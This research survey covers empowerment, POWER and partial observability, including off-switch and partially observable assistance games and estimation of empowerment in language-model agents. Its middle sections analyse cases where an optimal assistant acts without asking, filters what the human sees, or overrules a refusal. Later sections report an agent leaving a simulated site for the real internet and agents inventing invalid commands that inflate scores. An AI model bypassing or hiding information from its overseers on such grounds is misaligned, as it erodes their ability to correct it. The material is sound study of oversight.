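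Turner and colleagues suggest repairing empowerment by measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories. That works for the corridors, where it gives 2 bits for the second building and 1 for the first. But when part of the state is hidden, recording the whole trajectory is what allows a late lamp to count as influence. The repair would also need to use policies as the input and limit the output to things the agent could care about. Deciding what those things are brings back the choice of goals that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

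### Noisy sensors in physical systems

For robots and other continuous systems, the usual approach is to approximate the dynamics with linear equations and Gaussian noise. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, worked out the capacity from a control signal, such as the voltage applied to a motor over several seconds, to a noisy and incomplete sensor reading at the end. They have to limit the power of the signal, because an agent with unlimited power could drown out any noise and would have infinite capacity. With one control and one sensor, the capacity is

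½ log₂ (1 + variance due to the control signal ÷ variance due to noise)

In a linear system with Gaussian noise, one control and one sensor, empowerment is 1 bit when the signal's variance is three times that of the noise and 2 bits when it is fifteen times. Noise in either the sensor or the system reduces empowerment. With several controls and sensors, the best strategy puts more power into the directions in which the signal gets through most clearly.

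Tiomkin and colleagues mainly find that a longer control signal doesn't increase the capacity indefinitely. In their simulated example, the effect of old inputs gradually fades, so only the most recent stretch of the signal has much effect on the final reading. How long that stretch is depends on how quickly the system responds. This partly answers the complaint that horizons are arbitrary, since the dynamics can supply a natural one. It helps less with the choices that matter most in the theory of power-seeking, because outcomes d, x and y are permanent and a lever pulled a thousand steps ago still determines where the agent is.

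Their model is only partially observable in a limited sense, because the agent knows the initial state. Incomplete sensors restrict what counts as a result at the end, but the agent never has to act on a belief about which of several situations it is in. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) also begins from a known state. It describes the sensor as selecting the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control, with the full state as a special case.

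The choice of those parts can change behaviour considerably. Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents, each maximising its own empowerment, and the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In an earlier model, agents that tried to keep as many different views as possible within reach formed a cohesive flock with a shared heading. The two models differ in more than their sensors, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors. The comparison does show that "keeping options open" is too vague to predict even whether a group will stay together.

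### Influence and evidence share a channel

An agent that reacts to what it observes can also be influenced by its environment. Abel and colleagues call this plasticity and define it as the directed information from observations to actions. Swapping observations and actions gives the definition of empowerment, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. In poker, for example, how much Alice can influence Bob equals how much Bob responds to Alice.

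Plasticity requires uncertainty. If the environment is deterministic and has no hidden variation, the agent's past actions determine every observation, so the agent has nothing new to respond to. The lamp at the junction can influence the agent only because the bit could have had a different value.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period add up to no more than the information its actions and observations can carry. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a switch. At one end of the row, the light goes on and off at random and the switch does nothing, so the mouse receives as much new information as possible but has no influence. At the other end, the switch controls the light completely, and the mouse learns nothing new from the light. The rooms in between mix these two extremes.

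The two-lever example shows more clearly what this trade-off limits. A choice between two levers carries at most 1 bit. An agent that wants y and can see the lamp chooses its lever entirely from the reading, so its plasticity is 1 bit. Once we know the reading, we know both the lever and the outcome, so the directed information from the agent's action to the outcome is 0. An agent that ignores the lamp and pulls a lever at random has a plasticity of 0, and its action has 1 bit of influence on the outcome. By this measure, an agent that acts at random has more influence than one that always gets what it wants.

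The limit applies to the information that flows while an agent follows a given policy. It doesn't show that an agent with better sensors must be less able to achieve its goals. Abel and colleagues note that an agent can also alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment. A natural way to do this is to look before acting, which Good's theorem supports when looking sacrifices nothing.

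Csaky proves a related limit for any interface that can carry only b bits. If everything that connects an agent's actions with its observations passes through that interface, the agent's outward influence and the evidence that changes its actions can't total more than b bits. An agent with a narrow connection to the world may use most of it to control things that are easy to control, and so learn little about the things that matter.

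More generally, Csaky shows that knowledge, influence and successful prediction can come apart by any amount:

- An agent can know every hidden bit and have no empowerment, like one that sees the lamp from inside the dead end.
- It can have any amount of empowerment and know nothing about the hidden bits, like one with a large panel of switches that aren't connected to either lever.
- It can predict the final outcome perfectly without learning anything hidden, by forcing the outcome to a fixed value. Walking into the dead end does this.

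Csaky turns these separations into four small benchmarks. In three of them, the baseline agent fails to learn 4 hidden bits and succeeds 6.2% of the time. One of these agents maximises empowerment, and it sets an irrelevant 8-bit register instead of inspecting the hidden bits, which it later has to use. Another values only the information available at the next step, so it skips a preparatory move that reveals nothing by itself. The third makes its final prediction easy by overwriting the thing it has to predict. In the fourth benchmark, an agent trained on a coarse version of the task is left with 2 unresolved bits and succeeds 25% of the time. An agent using Csaky's objective, Bridge-Gap Pursuit, succeeds 100% of the time in all four.

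The size of the gap depends on how many bits the agent has to guess, since 6.2% is the chance of guessing four bits correctly (1 in 16) and 25% is the chance of guessing two. Csaky calculated the results exactly, with optimal planning for every objective, so poor search did not cause the failures. The comparison also favours Bridge-Gap Pursuit, because its designer tells it which hidden bits matter and rewards it for resolving them. The benchmarks are good evidence that maximising empowerment can leave an agent ignorant of things it will need, but weak evidence about how the new objective would perform when nobody knows the relevant bits in advance and the agent has to use learned estimators.

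### From influence to achieving goals

Empowerment ignores goals, whereas POWER is built on them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far one constrains the other for a measure similar to POWER. The paper considers a person who has one of N possible goals and a machine whose objective is to preserve the person's power. The measure, called individual power, combines the probabilities that the person would achieve each goal if they tried. It covers goals that are either achieved or not, while POWER averages over rewards of any size.

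The link is a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the person's goal and what then happens. If people with different goals reliably get what they want, an observer can work out the goal from the result. The paper proves that

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to states ≤ empowerment

With two equally likely goals, each achieved with probability c of at least 1/2, the floor is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. At the junction, a lamp with accuracy 0.75 lets the agent get its preferred outcome with probability 0.75, so the floor is 0.19 bits. The agent's empowerment is also 0.19 bits, so the floor is tight in this case.

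High individual power guarantees some minimum level of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee high individual power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a machine that can give a person one of two control panels for three steps. The first has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about, and it provides 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the person achieve any of four goals, and it provides 3.7 bits. A machine that maximises the person's empowerment gives them the useless panel, and adding more switches to that panel can make this mistake arbitrarily large.

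Goal revelation can't replace achievement either. Suppose people have one of two goals, and an interface gives people with each goal what people with the other goal want. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the result, so goal revelation stays the same, but nobody gets what they wanted. In the paper's example, goal revelation is 0.9 bits with and without the swap, while the chance of success falls from 90% to 0.

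Even without such traps, the measures often rank different states highest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no interface was scrambled. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. Goal revelation and the floor set by individual power were highest in the same state in 41.8%. The scores were clearly correlated, so empowerment is a reasonable rough guide in such environments, but the state with the highest empowerment is often not the best one.

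All of these results assume that everyone sees the full state, and the two-lever example shows why that assumption matters. In the late-lamp case, suppose an agent in the dark always pulls the left lever if it wants x and the right lever if it wants y. It succeeds half the time, so the floor is 0. When the lamp comes on, an observer can work out which lever the agent pulled and therefore its goal, so goal revelation and empowerment are both 1 bit. The chain still holds, but it guarantees nothing about success.

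Now suppose the agent sees the bit before it acts, but the record contains only the lever and the outcome. The agent achieves its goal every time, so the floor and goal revelation are both 1 bit. In the record, however, each lever is followed by x half the time and y half the time, so the directed information from lever to outcome is 0, and so is the capacity calculated from that record. The inequality fails here because it would require 1 to be at most 0.

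The proof fails because it assumes that the goal affects the result only through the recorded actions and states, but this agent matches its action to a bit that the record omits. Adding the bit to the record restores the chain. Treating the agent's policy as the input to the channel also restores it, and an agent with one policy that secures x and another that secures y then has an empowerment of 1 bit. Without either change, someone who estimates an agent's empowerment from a log of its actions and their visible results could conclude that it has no influence when it has complete control.

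## What changes when an AI and its human overseer see different things?

When an AI and its overseer see different things, the AI sometimes does best by not letting the overseer decide, even if both want exactly the same outcome. Staying switched on is the simplest case of keeping options open, because shutdown ends all the agent's other options. The earlier models had one agent and one set of observations, but shutdown also involves an overseer, and whether the AI should defer to the overseer depends on what each of them can see.

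### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a human's payoff but doesn't know whether the human would like a certain action. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human who knows the payoff allows the action only if it is good, so deferring is never worse for the robot than its other options. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For example, suppose an AI assistant thinks an expensive hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to its user Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average, while asking first is worth 18, because Alice approves with probability 0.6 and then gains 30 on average.

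The robot gains by waiting for the human only if it is unsure what the human wants and the human's answer depends on the action's value. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. A robot that already knows the payoff gains nothing by waiting and can lose if the human might choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

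### Private observations on both sides

In this first game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The game starts in a random state, and the human and the assistant each receive a private observation of it. The assistant then acts, shuts itself off or asks the human whether to act, and the human answers. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Asking does not lower the payoff, and both players know the rules.

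The main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files, and the assistant has a piece of code that might do it. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a utility of 0.

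| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the expected payoff is 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human gives the same answers as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, which raises the expected payoff to 7/4. An assistant that never asked would get only 1/2.

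The human is being rational in refusing on version 1.0, because they can't see the code and the assistant has no way to tell them what it has seen. If the assistant could report the code type, the human would approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones. The expected payoff would then be 2, and the assistant could always ask.

Private information doesn't always lead the assistant to act alone. Suppose an assistant at the junction in the two-lever example can see the lamp, and the only question is whether to pull the left lever. If it doesn't, the pair gets d, worth 0.6. One of x and y is worth 0.9 and the other 0.2, and only the human knows which. If the assistant always asks, the human always refuses, because pulling the lever is worth 0.55 on average and d is worth 0.6. The pair does better if the assistant shuts itself off when the bit is 0 and asks when it is 1. The human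 can then infer from a request that the left lever leads to y, and the expected payoff rises to 0.675. If d were worth only 0.5, the best assistant would pull the lever without asking when the bit is 0.

### More information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human's reveal about the state, always asking is optimal. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, never asking is optimal. Neither result requires anyone to see the whole state. Between these extremes, they show that deference can fall as the human learns more. In a variant of their game, the computer runs one of three versions and the code is one of two types, with all six combinations equally likely.

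| Payoff if the code runs | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks. The human approves only on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If the human sees the full number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The human approves type B on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The expected payoff is 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always asked.

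The change comes from how the human responds to requests on version 1.1. If the human can't tell version 1.1 from 1.0, they would refuse a request on version 1.1, so running type A without asking would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1. If the human can recognise version 1.1, they approve requests there because the code is worth 1/2 on average. Type A then loses 2 on version 1.1 whether or not the assistant asks, so running it without asking makes the result no worse there and still gains 1 on version 1.0.

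Giving the assistant less information can also reduce deference. In another example, an assistant can fix the bugs in a programmer's code. Its fixes always help a novice but help an expert only when there are many bugs. If the assistant can distinguish few, some and many bugs, it asks the programmer before acting when there are few or some. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

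In these examples, better information can increase or decrease deference, but it always raises the payoff. Garber and colleagues use a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya to prove that more informative observations never lower the payoff of the best pair of policies. Observations become less informative, in this sense, when noise is added to each player's observations separately, though the noise can depend on a shared random event. Combining both players' observations and then discarding some of the result doesn't count, because it can tell a player something new. Suppose the human and the assistant each see one of two random bits, and the action pays 2 if the bits differ and −1 if they match. Their best expected payoff is 3/4. If the human instead learns only whether the bits differ and the assistant learns nothing, their best expected payoff is 1, even though they know less between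 them.

Free messages have much the same effects as observations. A larger choice of messages never lowers the best payoff, and an assistant that can report everything it sees can always ask the human without lowering that payoff. But an assistant may ask less often when it has one more possible message, or when the human has fewer. One reason is that a message is more precise if it covers fewer cases. For example, an assistant with two messages may use them to tell the human which of two difficult cases it faces, and handle a third case without asking, because using either message for that case too would make the message less precise.

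These effects can occur even when the human infers nothing from the assistant's choice to ask. Garber and colleagues also consider this case, which may be closer to how people behave. When this human learns more, the assistant can still defer less, and the payoff can now fall too.

### Hiding information in order to convey it

An assistant may also influence what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a broader class of games with many steps and actions. The human and the assistant share a reward function whose details only the human knows, and each has private observations. They define interference as giving the human a less informative view when another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward. They prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies includes interference.

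In one example, a human chooses a software version to install from a list. An AI assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, but it can only remove entries from the list. Suppose there are two versions and exactly one works. A human who sees the full list picks the right one half the time. If the assistant removes the version that doesn't work, the human always picks the right one, even without knowing that the assistant filtered the list.

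This seems to conflict with Good's theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker in expectation. The theorem assumes that nothing else changes, but showing the full list also removes evidence of what the assistant knows. The full list looks the same whichever version works, while the entries left in the filtered list depend on the assistant's knowledge. That evidence is more useful to the human than the entries the filter removes.

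Emmons and colleagues recover a version of the theorem by judging the assistant's whole policy. A human who knows the rule for removing entries can infer from the filtered list which versions work, so the policy is informative. Every game has an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this sense. The assistant also never needs to interfere through single actions if it has no private information or can send the human unlimited free messages. Emmons and colleagues doubt that the second condition often holds in practice, because messages take time to read, and people and AI systems can misunderstand each other.

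The same incentives can lead an assistant to reveal bad news. In another example, an assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment's expected reward is −0.5, so the human doesn't run it. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation, for an average reward of 0.5, so an optimal assistant turns logging on.

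The assistant may have other reasons to interfere with what the human sees when the human doesn't play optimally. If people pick whatever they like best at each step, their choices may not reveal the preferences the assistant needs to learn, and a different view of the options could make those choices more revealing. People may also make more mistakes with full information. Suppose one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth 1 or 7. A summary shows which is better, and a full manual also shows by how much. If the human errs more often when less seems to be at stake, as in a standard model of noisy choice, the expected value can be about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

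Emmons and colleagues simulated a game in which a human chooses among five products and the assistant can hide some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding products, until doing so took away too much of the human's information.

### When the human's answer isn't worth following

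The argument for deference also assumes that the AI expects to benefit from the human's answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes two ways this assumption can fail for an AI that wants only to satisfy the human.

First, the AI may not value information, because it may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free evidence, because the evidence might mislead it. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities can refuse it too. Even an expected-utility maximiser may refuse it if it suspects that it will update incorrectly. Neth argues that an advanced AI should have some doubt about its own updating, because any physical system can malfunction and exact Bayesian updating is often computationally infeasible.

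Second, the answer may not reflect what the human wants. Suppose the AI now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, because of a bad connection or because she is deceiving herself, asking is worth

40.5 − 41ε

which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, asking is worth 39.68. Even after a refusal, the AI would estimate the hotel's value to Alice at about 2.8, so it would still want to book.

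This AI satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem, but the theorem shows only that hearing Alice's answer does no harm. Deferring also means obeying her answer, which removes the option of booking after she refuses.

One reply is that an AI should overrule Alice if it has good reason to think her refusal is a mistake. Neth accepts that this can be rational, but points out that it depends on the AI's initial beliefs about what Alice wants. The off-switch game was supposed to make an AI safe without requiring its designers to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs may be just as hard. This is a serious problem for the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, though in this example a small built-in preference for obeying would outweigh the loss of 0.32 and make the AI defer anyway.

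The human can also be too trusting. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, considers a warehouse robot that can either act or ask. The robot has detected that retrieving an item will make a shelf collapse, giving a payoff of −840. The operator can't see the damage and thinks there is a 70% chance that the shelf is sound, in which case the payoff would be 430. The operator therefore expects an average gain of 49 and would approve if asked. Since asking lowers the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change the decision, the robot goes ahead. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would respond to a request by stopping the retrieval. Tong shows that over repeated rounds the operator can learn to intervene, either from what happens after the robot acts or from the robot's requests.

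### Shared goals are not most goals

Unlike the theorems about most goals, the off-switch and assistance games fix the AI's aim, to get the human what they want, and vary who knows what. The assistant in the File Deletion Game has no further plans that shutdown would interrupt, and bypasses the human only because it knows the human would turn down something useful. An AI whose goal differed from the human's would lack even the original reason to defer, so these models are a favourable case for deference.

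Most of the surprising results also show only that a game with a certain property exists. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in the real world. As a rough check, we can rearrange the four payoffs of the File Deletion Game, leaving shutdown at 0. Of the 24 arrangements, 8 put both good payoffs in the same row, so the human can tell good from bad and always asking is optimal. Another 8 put them in the same column, so the assistant can tell good from bad and does best to shut itself off when it sees the bad type of code. The remaining third, including the original game, put the good payoffs on a diagonal. Neither player can then identify them alone, and the best assistant has to run one type of code without asking the human.

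Bypassing the human maximises the shared payoff by construction, but Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference part of the objective instead. The agent has several separate utilities in strict order of priority. Deference and keeping the off switch usable are among those that rank above its task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, in a single round of an adapted partially observable game. The guarantee comes from the order of priority, so it doesn't require the human to know better than the AI. But deferring can lower the payoff. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that can't explain what it has seen scores 3/4 of a point less on average if it always asks.

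A guarantee that holds for one agent may also fail for a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are corrigible on their own can become incorrigible together when they respond strategically to one another.

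## Can power be estimated for agents trained on observations?

Researchers can estimate quantities related to power for agents trained on observations, but these estimates don't yet show how much power an agent loses by having a limited view. Belief POWER, the average over goals of the best value an agent can get using its observations, can rarely be computed outside toy examples. Researchers therefore estimate substitutes for it, using neural networks to compress observations. A low estimate can mean that the agent has few options or that the network fails to represent them.

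### Why belief POWER is hard to compute

The obvious method is to draw goals at random, solve the POMDP for each one and average the results. Drawing enough goals is easy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard error of 0.01 requires at most 2,500 goals, and only about 560 for the two-lever junction with the lamp on.

Solving the POMDPs is the hard part. Known algorithms solve MDPs in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the partially observable version is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it. The version with no observations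 is NP-complete, which is probably easier. Observations help the agent but make the problem harder to solve, because the solution must include a response to everything the agent might see instead of a single sequence of actions.

Approximation doesn't help in the worst case. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy worth even 1% of the optimum over a finite horizon, unless every PSPACE problem can be solved in polynomial time. Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. With discounting, an algorithm can still approximate the optimal value to any precision, but it may never settle a case where the optimum equals the threshold. For agents that maximise average reward, Lusena and colleagues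 showed that even a guaranteed approximation is impossible. The 2021 power-seeking theorems whose conditions are easiest to meet are about such agents.

These are worst-case results for a single reward function. They carry over to belief POWER if the distribution over reward functions is unrestricted, because putting all the weight on one reward function reduces belief POWER to the value of one POMDP. They don't prove that averaging over independent uniform rewards is equally hard.

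Planning is easier in some POMDPs. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives an algorithm that takes only somewhat longer than polynomial time if different beliefs about the state always lead to sufficiently different observations. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) weakens this condition, requiring that a decoder could guess the state correctly from the latest observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Over enough steps, at least one guess is almost certainly right. The planner can't identify which one, but it can keep probabilities for when the last correct guess occurred and approximate its belief from the recent history.

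The exponent in the algorithm's running time is proportional to 1/ρ. If a thousand states look identical, ρ is at most 0.001, so the guarantee is weakest when observations reveal the least about the state. The result also assumes that rewards depend on observations, so it doesn't directly cover goals about hidden states.

An analyst who can't solve the POMDPs can still bound belief POWER. Average state POWER is an upper bound and requires solving only MDPs. The average value of whatever policies the analyst can find is a lower bound. But calculating these bounds requires a model of the environment, and nobody has one for an environment like the web.

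### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tracks an agent's ability to pursue a few auxiliary goals instead of averaging over all of them. Its purpose is to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking equipment while it does its job. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − λ × the average, over auxiliary goals i, of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing) |

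where R is the ordinary reward, Q_i is the value the agent could get for goal i after an action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because of the absolute value, gaining ability costs the agent as much as losing it.

What the agent can see affects which actions this penalty discourages. Suppose the only auxiliary goal values d at 0.6, x at 0.2 and y at 0.9, and that delay doesn't reduce these values. With the lamp on, an agent waiting outside the two doors can get 0.9. Entering the dead end lowers this to 0.6, for a penalty of 0.3λ, while entering the junction incurs no penalty. With the lamp off, an agent waiting outside can get 0.6, from the dead end. Entering the dead end then incurs no penalty, while entering the junction incurs a penalty of 0.05λ. A designer who calculated Q_i as if the agent could see the bit with the lamp off would penalise entering the dead end instead of the junction.

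The main large test of AUP was in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* and said that AUP needed further research before it could handle environments so large and changeable. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then adapted AUP to the game in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. They used the images from this phase to train an encoder that compressed each image to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this arbitrary goal, and the last 3.9 million learning its real task with the AUP penalty.

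The tasks rewarded the agent for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, so the researchers measured side effects by how much the final green patterns differed from those that would have developed without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm run without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
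|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells, with random sources of new cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, although Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments they had trained them in. Agents given a simpler penalty for any change to the starting state caused fewer side effects in some tasks but consistently earned less reward.

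The penalty isn't an estimate of POWER, however. An average over goals should become more accurate as the number of goals grows, but four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal is enough because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve.

A small penalty could mean that an action leaves the agent's abilities intact, or that the encoder's single number doesn't reflect what the action destroyed. The encoder received shrunken greyscale images, so it may have missed some differences between green cells and others. In SafeLife, the researchers could check the green cells directly, but a designer who doesn't know which side effects matter can't make such a check.

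Turner and colleagues list partially observable environments among those where nobody had evaluated AUP, although their own agent saw only a 25-by-25-cell window around itself. They varied the penalty size, the number of goals, the encoder and the number of training environments, but not the window. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), a later project on side effects in SafeLife, mentions AUP as an alternative to the game's own measure. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the same experiment.

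### Learning empowerment from images

Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into its later sensor readings, so estimating it doesn't require a sample of goals. But calculating it exactly is practical only in small environments. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) develops a fast approximation and tests it on a simulated pendulum whose equations were already known. Even an exact low score could mean either that the agent has little control or that its sensors miss the effects of its actions. If the score is calculated from the output of a learned encoder, the encoder may also have discarded those effects.

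Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, removed the need for known equations. Their estimator, Latent-GCE, works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the researchers divide the record into a starting observation, a sequence of actions and the observation that follows it.
2. One encoder compresses the observations and another compresses the action sequences. Decoders try to reconstruct the originals, which discourages the encoders from dropping information.
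3. A further network takes the compressed starting observation and produces a matrix G. Training adjusts all the networks so that G multiplied by the compressed actions predicts the compressed later observation.
4. The singular values of G show how strongly the actions can move the outcome in each independent direction. A standard formula converts them into a channel capacity, given a limit on the total power of the actions.
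5. The agent receives this capacity as its reward, learns to seek states where it is high, and collects new data.

In the main test, the estimator received 64-by-64-pixel images of a pendulum. A single image doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving, so Zhao and colleagues combined two consecutive frames. The estimates closely resembled the values calculated from the pendulum's equations and were highest near the upright position. An agent rewarded only with these estimates learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it. An earlier learned estimator failed to give the upright position a high score. Latent-GCE also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing, but it used the robot's numerical state instead of images.

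The pendulum example shows that an encoder can preserve the relevant options when the important object is easy to see, but not that a low score elsewhere would be reliable. Suppose actions can move the outcome in two directions with equal strength, and the capacity is 2 bits. If the encoder discards one direction, the estimate falls to 1.4 bits, even with all the signal power going to the other. Training the encoder to reconstruct observations gives only limited protection against this, because a lamp that occupies one pixel in 4,096 adds very little to the reconstruction error, even though it determines which lever the agent should pull at the junction.

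Like most work on empowerment, Latent-GCE also uses fixed action sequences, so it leaves out the benefit of reacting to new observations.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text, so the same situation can appear in many wordings. An estimator that counts each wording as a separate state will rarely encounter the same state twice. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) addresses this with a method called EELMA.

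EELMA takes the current observation, the action and an observation from a random later step in an agent's text record, and a language encoder turns each into a list of numbers. The method then learns to distinguish the true later observation from observations in other runs, once using the current observation alone and once using the action as well. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action adds about the future.

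Effective empowerment depends on the agent's own choices, not on the most informative distribution of actions. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero, however many alternatives it has. Song and colleagues therefore collect runs in which the agent pursues many different goals.

EELMA was first tested on moving around a grid and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where power could be calculated by counting. The rank correlation between its estimates and the counts was between 0.80 and 0.94. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The agents' average reward also fell.

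The results were more mixed on realistic tasks, which were tested with models from 2025 or earlier. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, but only four models were tested. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, and reasoning about prices may have been the main difficulty there. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. Simpler measures, such as how many different states an agent visited, did worse, with correlations of at most 0.16.

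High scores can also be misleading. In a simulated customer-service test, larger models scored higher on airline tasks and were also better at completing them. On retail tasks, which every model nearly always failed, the smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages. One model scored well on the simulated Reddit site partly because it left the site for the real internet in about 40% of its runs.

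The test most relevant to power-seeking required an agent to find a username and password on one page and enter them on another. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Without that memory, it failed all 20 attempts. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure must include estimation error. Still, the difference suggests the method could help monitors notice when an agent gains access.

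Song and colleagues also show that a low score can come from the text alone. They had a small language model reword the descriptions of the game states before EELMA analysed them. The average estimate hardly changed on the grid, but in the Tower of Hanoi it fell from 0.223 to 0.025 bits. The puzzle still offered the same moves, so information about them was lost in the rewording or the encoder. In the main results, the typical error for reworded puzzles is only 0.127 bits per state, yet the average estimate is 0.27 bits below the true average. The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same states with the same weights.

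### The agent's view and the estimator's view

Song and colleagues define effective empowerment using the full state and offer only a brief formula for partially observable environments, which replaces states with observations. Neither version measures what an agent loses by not seeing the state. Suppose an agent at the two levers is equally likely to want x or y. If it can see the bit, it always pulls the right lever for its goal. If it can't, it pulls the left lever for x and the right lever for y, and succeeds half the time. An ideal estimator would give these results:

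| Agent | Success rate | Estimate if the text before the choice includes the bit | Estimate if the text omits the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the bit | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Doesn't see the bit | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The power estimate depends only on the information in the estimator's record, which could easily be incomplete in practice. For example, an agent might remember a password from an earlier page when the record includes only the current one.

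None of the SafeLife, pendulum or language-model experiments described here measures an agent's power while varying how much of the state it can observe in the same environment. Rewording the puzzle changed the estimator's input. Giving agents a longer memory raised their estimated empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits, but the puzzle's full state was always visible, so the extra memory didn't reveal anything hidden. The login test comes closest, because the password was no longer on the screen when the agent needed it. However, the comparison with and without memory measured successful logins, not empowerment.

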